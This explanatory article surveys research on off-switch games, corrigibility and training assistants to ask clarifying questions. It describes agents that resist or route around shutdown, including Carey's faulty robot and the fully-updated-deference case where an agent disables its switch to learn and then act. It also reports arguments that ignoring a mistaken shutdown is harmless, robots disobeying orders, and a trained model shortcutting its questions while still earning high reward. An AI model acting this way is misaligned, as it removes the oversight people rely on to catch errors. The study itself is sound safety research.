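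A KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds of asking versus stopping. If the reference model imitates people who ask often, the policy will ask often too. But the objective does not make it ask more about this uncertain action than about one that is certainly worth −1, where the answer could not help.

Pessimism about uncertain rewards doesn't solve this by itself either. The pessimistic score for acting is −11.3 at α = 1, so an agent will stop and forgo the 5 if it doesn't consider what it could learn by asking.

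### What the gain from asking requires

The gain of 5 depends on a reward posterior, a model of how the reward affects people's choices, and future evidence. If the agent treated permission as a coin toss unrelated to U, it would value asking at −0.5 and prefer to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an off switch to lightning, which can also shut a robot down but gives it no information about its behaviour.

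An example from the paper on assistance games shows the need for further evidence. A person makes two items, paperclips or staples, and then a robot makes a large batch on its own. The person's reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that θ is between 0 and 1/3. It will learn nothing more, so its best policy is to act as if θ were 1/6, the average. It makes 90 staples, although it is still unsure about θ.

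Ordinary RLHF usually has none of this, and its reward model scores a clarifying question before the user answers it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that training assistants to produce highly rated single responses therefore discourages them from asking questions or hedging.

### When people make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking in the example is worth 5 − 11e. It still beats stopping as long as the person is wrong less than 45% of the time. A more confident agent tolerates far fewer mistakes:

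| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Best value without asking | Gain from asking someone who is always right | Error rate above which asking does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 45% |
| 95% | 8.9 | 0.6 | 5.9% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0% |

For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the gain as

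σ²·E[h′(U)] − |μ|·P(override),

where h′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. Their example of a case where the robot shouldn't defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would say little about whether it was right.

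Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made the robot defer more but achieve less, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the person's preferences from them. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. It obeys less as it learns more, and eventually follows an order only when the order is correct.

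This is good only if the robot's model is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often, and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model, fitted to that order alone, would have led it to the same action. If it often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

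### Doubt that misses the error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to accept shutdown. In its example, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has the wrong sign and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54.

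The faulty robot is exactly as uncertain about θ as its designers intended, but it prefers the risky action whichever value of θ is true, so an order to shut down cannot change its preference. The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The highest possible payoff in this game is 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

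Hard-coding the robot to shut down on command restores a positive value, because the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, earning 0.9 on average. However, the faulty version will take a route on which the switch doesn't work if there is one. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even the correct version shut itself down. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible being right, such as one small verified module, rather than on the entire prior and reward function.

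A mistaken model of people can have a similar effect. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The person wants shape A, which needs its next block at the side. Shape B allows the next block at the side or on top. A naive robot assumes that the person chooses at random among the moves that suit their shape, so it considers a block at the side only twice as likely if the person wants A. If the robot initially gives A a 25% probability, seeing the person place a block at the side raises this to only 40%, and the robot completes B. When the initial probability is below one third, the person has no move that would prevent this.

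The robot does better if it assumes that people choose moves partly to inform it, which they have reason to do. In the paperclip example, someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, but should make one of each item. This lowers the immediate reward by 0.02, but leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in a class of games like the one with the blocks, a robot that interprets moves this way lets the person achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed at first.

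### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on reward uncertainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who call it the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learnt everything it expects to learn about the reward, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown earlier so that it can finish learning and act on what it has learnt.

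The off-switch example shows how this could happen. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, so asking is worth 3.9. If the agent can disable the switch and find out the action's value by itself, and doing so lowers the payoff by 0.1, that plan is worth 4.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information about the reward in their game, and that other sources could give the agent a reason to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

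Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because then people's decisions can't resolve it either, and the agent acts on the average.

Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent which has correctly learnt what people want does no harm by ignoring a mistaken shutdown. In the example, people are better off with 4.9 than with 3.9. They argue that harm occurs only if the agent's prior excludes the true reward or the agent misreads the evidence, which are separate problems. Critics answer that people want an off switch for exactly these situations. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Because it is unsure only about the colour, it has no reason to ask whether people want the paperclips.

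The critics are right that uncertainty can't replace a sound prior and a sound model of human error. The defenders' argument is strongest for agents that still have much to learn about their users, as today's assistants do. How long uncertainty would offer protection depends on how quickly an agent becomes confident and whether its confidence is justified.

*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the person knows U, but *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later version in which private information can lead even an agent that shares people's goals to resist shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee that the agent accepts correction in a one-step game of this kind. This approach changes what the agent values instead of relying on doubt about the reward, so the agent's deference need not fade as it learns about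 people's preferences.

### A learned assistant in Minecraft

For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve except in toy problems with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can also place and break blocks. Both gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

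With standard reinforcement learning using PPO, the assistant mostly learnt to do nothing, because its guesses about the house were usually wrong and lost it points. The best of four PPO versions built 7% of the house. The assistant had not learnt to tell when it knew enough to help, although its inaction might look like caution.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. Its network predicts what the person will do next and the probability of each type of block at each location. The block probabilities serve as an approximate reward posterior. A search algorithm uses both predictions to plan. The assistant built 27% of the house, and a simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the policy had apparently learned what the explicit predictions contributed.

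Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learnt from corrections, often removing the remaining misplaced blocks after a participant broke one or two.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent that maintains a belief about the reward and updates it from people's behaviour. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the agent's prior was about right, and it had no off switch to disable. They only sketch a version for language models, in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the conversation completed it.

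### Training language models to ask

Most work on getting language models to ask questions trains that behaviour directly. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that clarifying questions are still rare in practice and describes a method by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi. The method simulates users' replies, scores each candidate question by the accuracy of the final answer, and uses DPO to train the model to ask good questions only when they are needed. The scores reflect how useful the user's reply is, but the trained model has no explicit belief about what the user wants.

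Several reinforcement learning methods train language models to ask clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Qwen2.5 models first learn to imitate selected conversations, then train for up to 300 GRPO steps with up to three clarifying questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the true request. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a judge records which missing details the model's questions covered. A model trained this way may well learn to recognize when a request is ambiguous, but it could also earn the reward by learning that certain kinds of prompt call for a question.

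Such habits can be fragile. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests dialogues in which the model has to work out what the user is referring to, and compares the number of questions it asks with the number an oracle needs. In one of its GRPO runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or more, yet still earned a reward of 0.881. The table shows how often each method gave a correct answer after the right number of questions:

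| Training method | Two questions needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method | 62.3% | 20.0% |

Imitating good examples worked better than either reinforcement learning method. A policy that asks at the right time may therefore be copying people who were uncertain, and further training on reward can gradually remove that behaviour.

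### Calculating whether a question is worth asking

Researchers can test whether an agent asks questions out of uncertainty or habit by varying how useful the answers would be. An agent that reasons about its uncertainty should ask less when users can easily correct it afterwards, even if their requests are just as ambiguous.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their method, REVOIR, leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. In the question-answering experiments, the model generates five guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible question, REVOIR simulates the user's answer, updates the weights on the guesses, and estimates the value of the best response. It asks a question only if this value, minus a penalty for the question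 and answer, exceeds the value of responding now.

When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR with Llama-3.1-8B led to fewer clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, than any other method in the comparison. One of those methods used the same weighted guesses but kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold, so the weighted guesses alone did not produce the right behaviour. More reasoning did not produce it either. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low".

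In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule in *Value of Information* and apply it to tasks from casual games to medical diagnosis.

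REVOIR maintains something like a rough reward posterior. The language model's own judgements determine the weight on each of five guesses about what the user wants, and if all five are wrong, REVOIR may confidently skip the question that would have revealed the right answer. The users were simulated. The procedure around the model maintains the posterior, and only for one conversation, so it isn't evidence of whether reinforcement learning on a proxy reward left any uncertainty in the policy itself.

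A model can ask good questions and still do the work badly. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), coding agents receive incomplete instructions and get the remaining requirements from a simulated user as they work. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models, but missing information was rarely the only cause of failure. The models also introduced bugs and forgot requirements the user had already given.

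An agent that asks for guidance will not necessarily stop when told to. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes clarification, in which the agent stays in control, from deferral, in which it hands the decision to someone else. An agent that asks which of two files to delete, for example, might not let the user cancel the deletion. To test whether it would, an experiment would have to give the agent a way to ignore or disable the user's command to cancel, and a reward for doing so.
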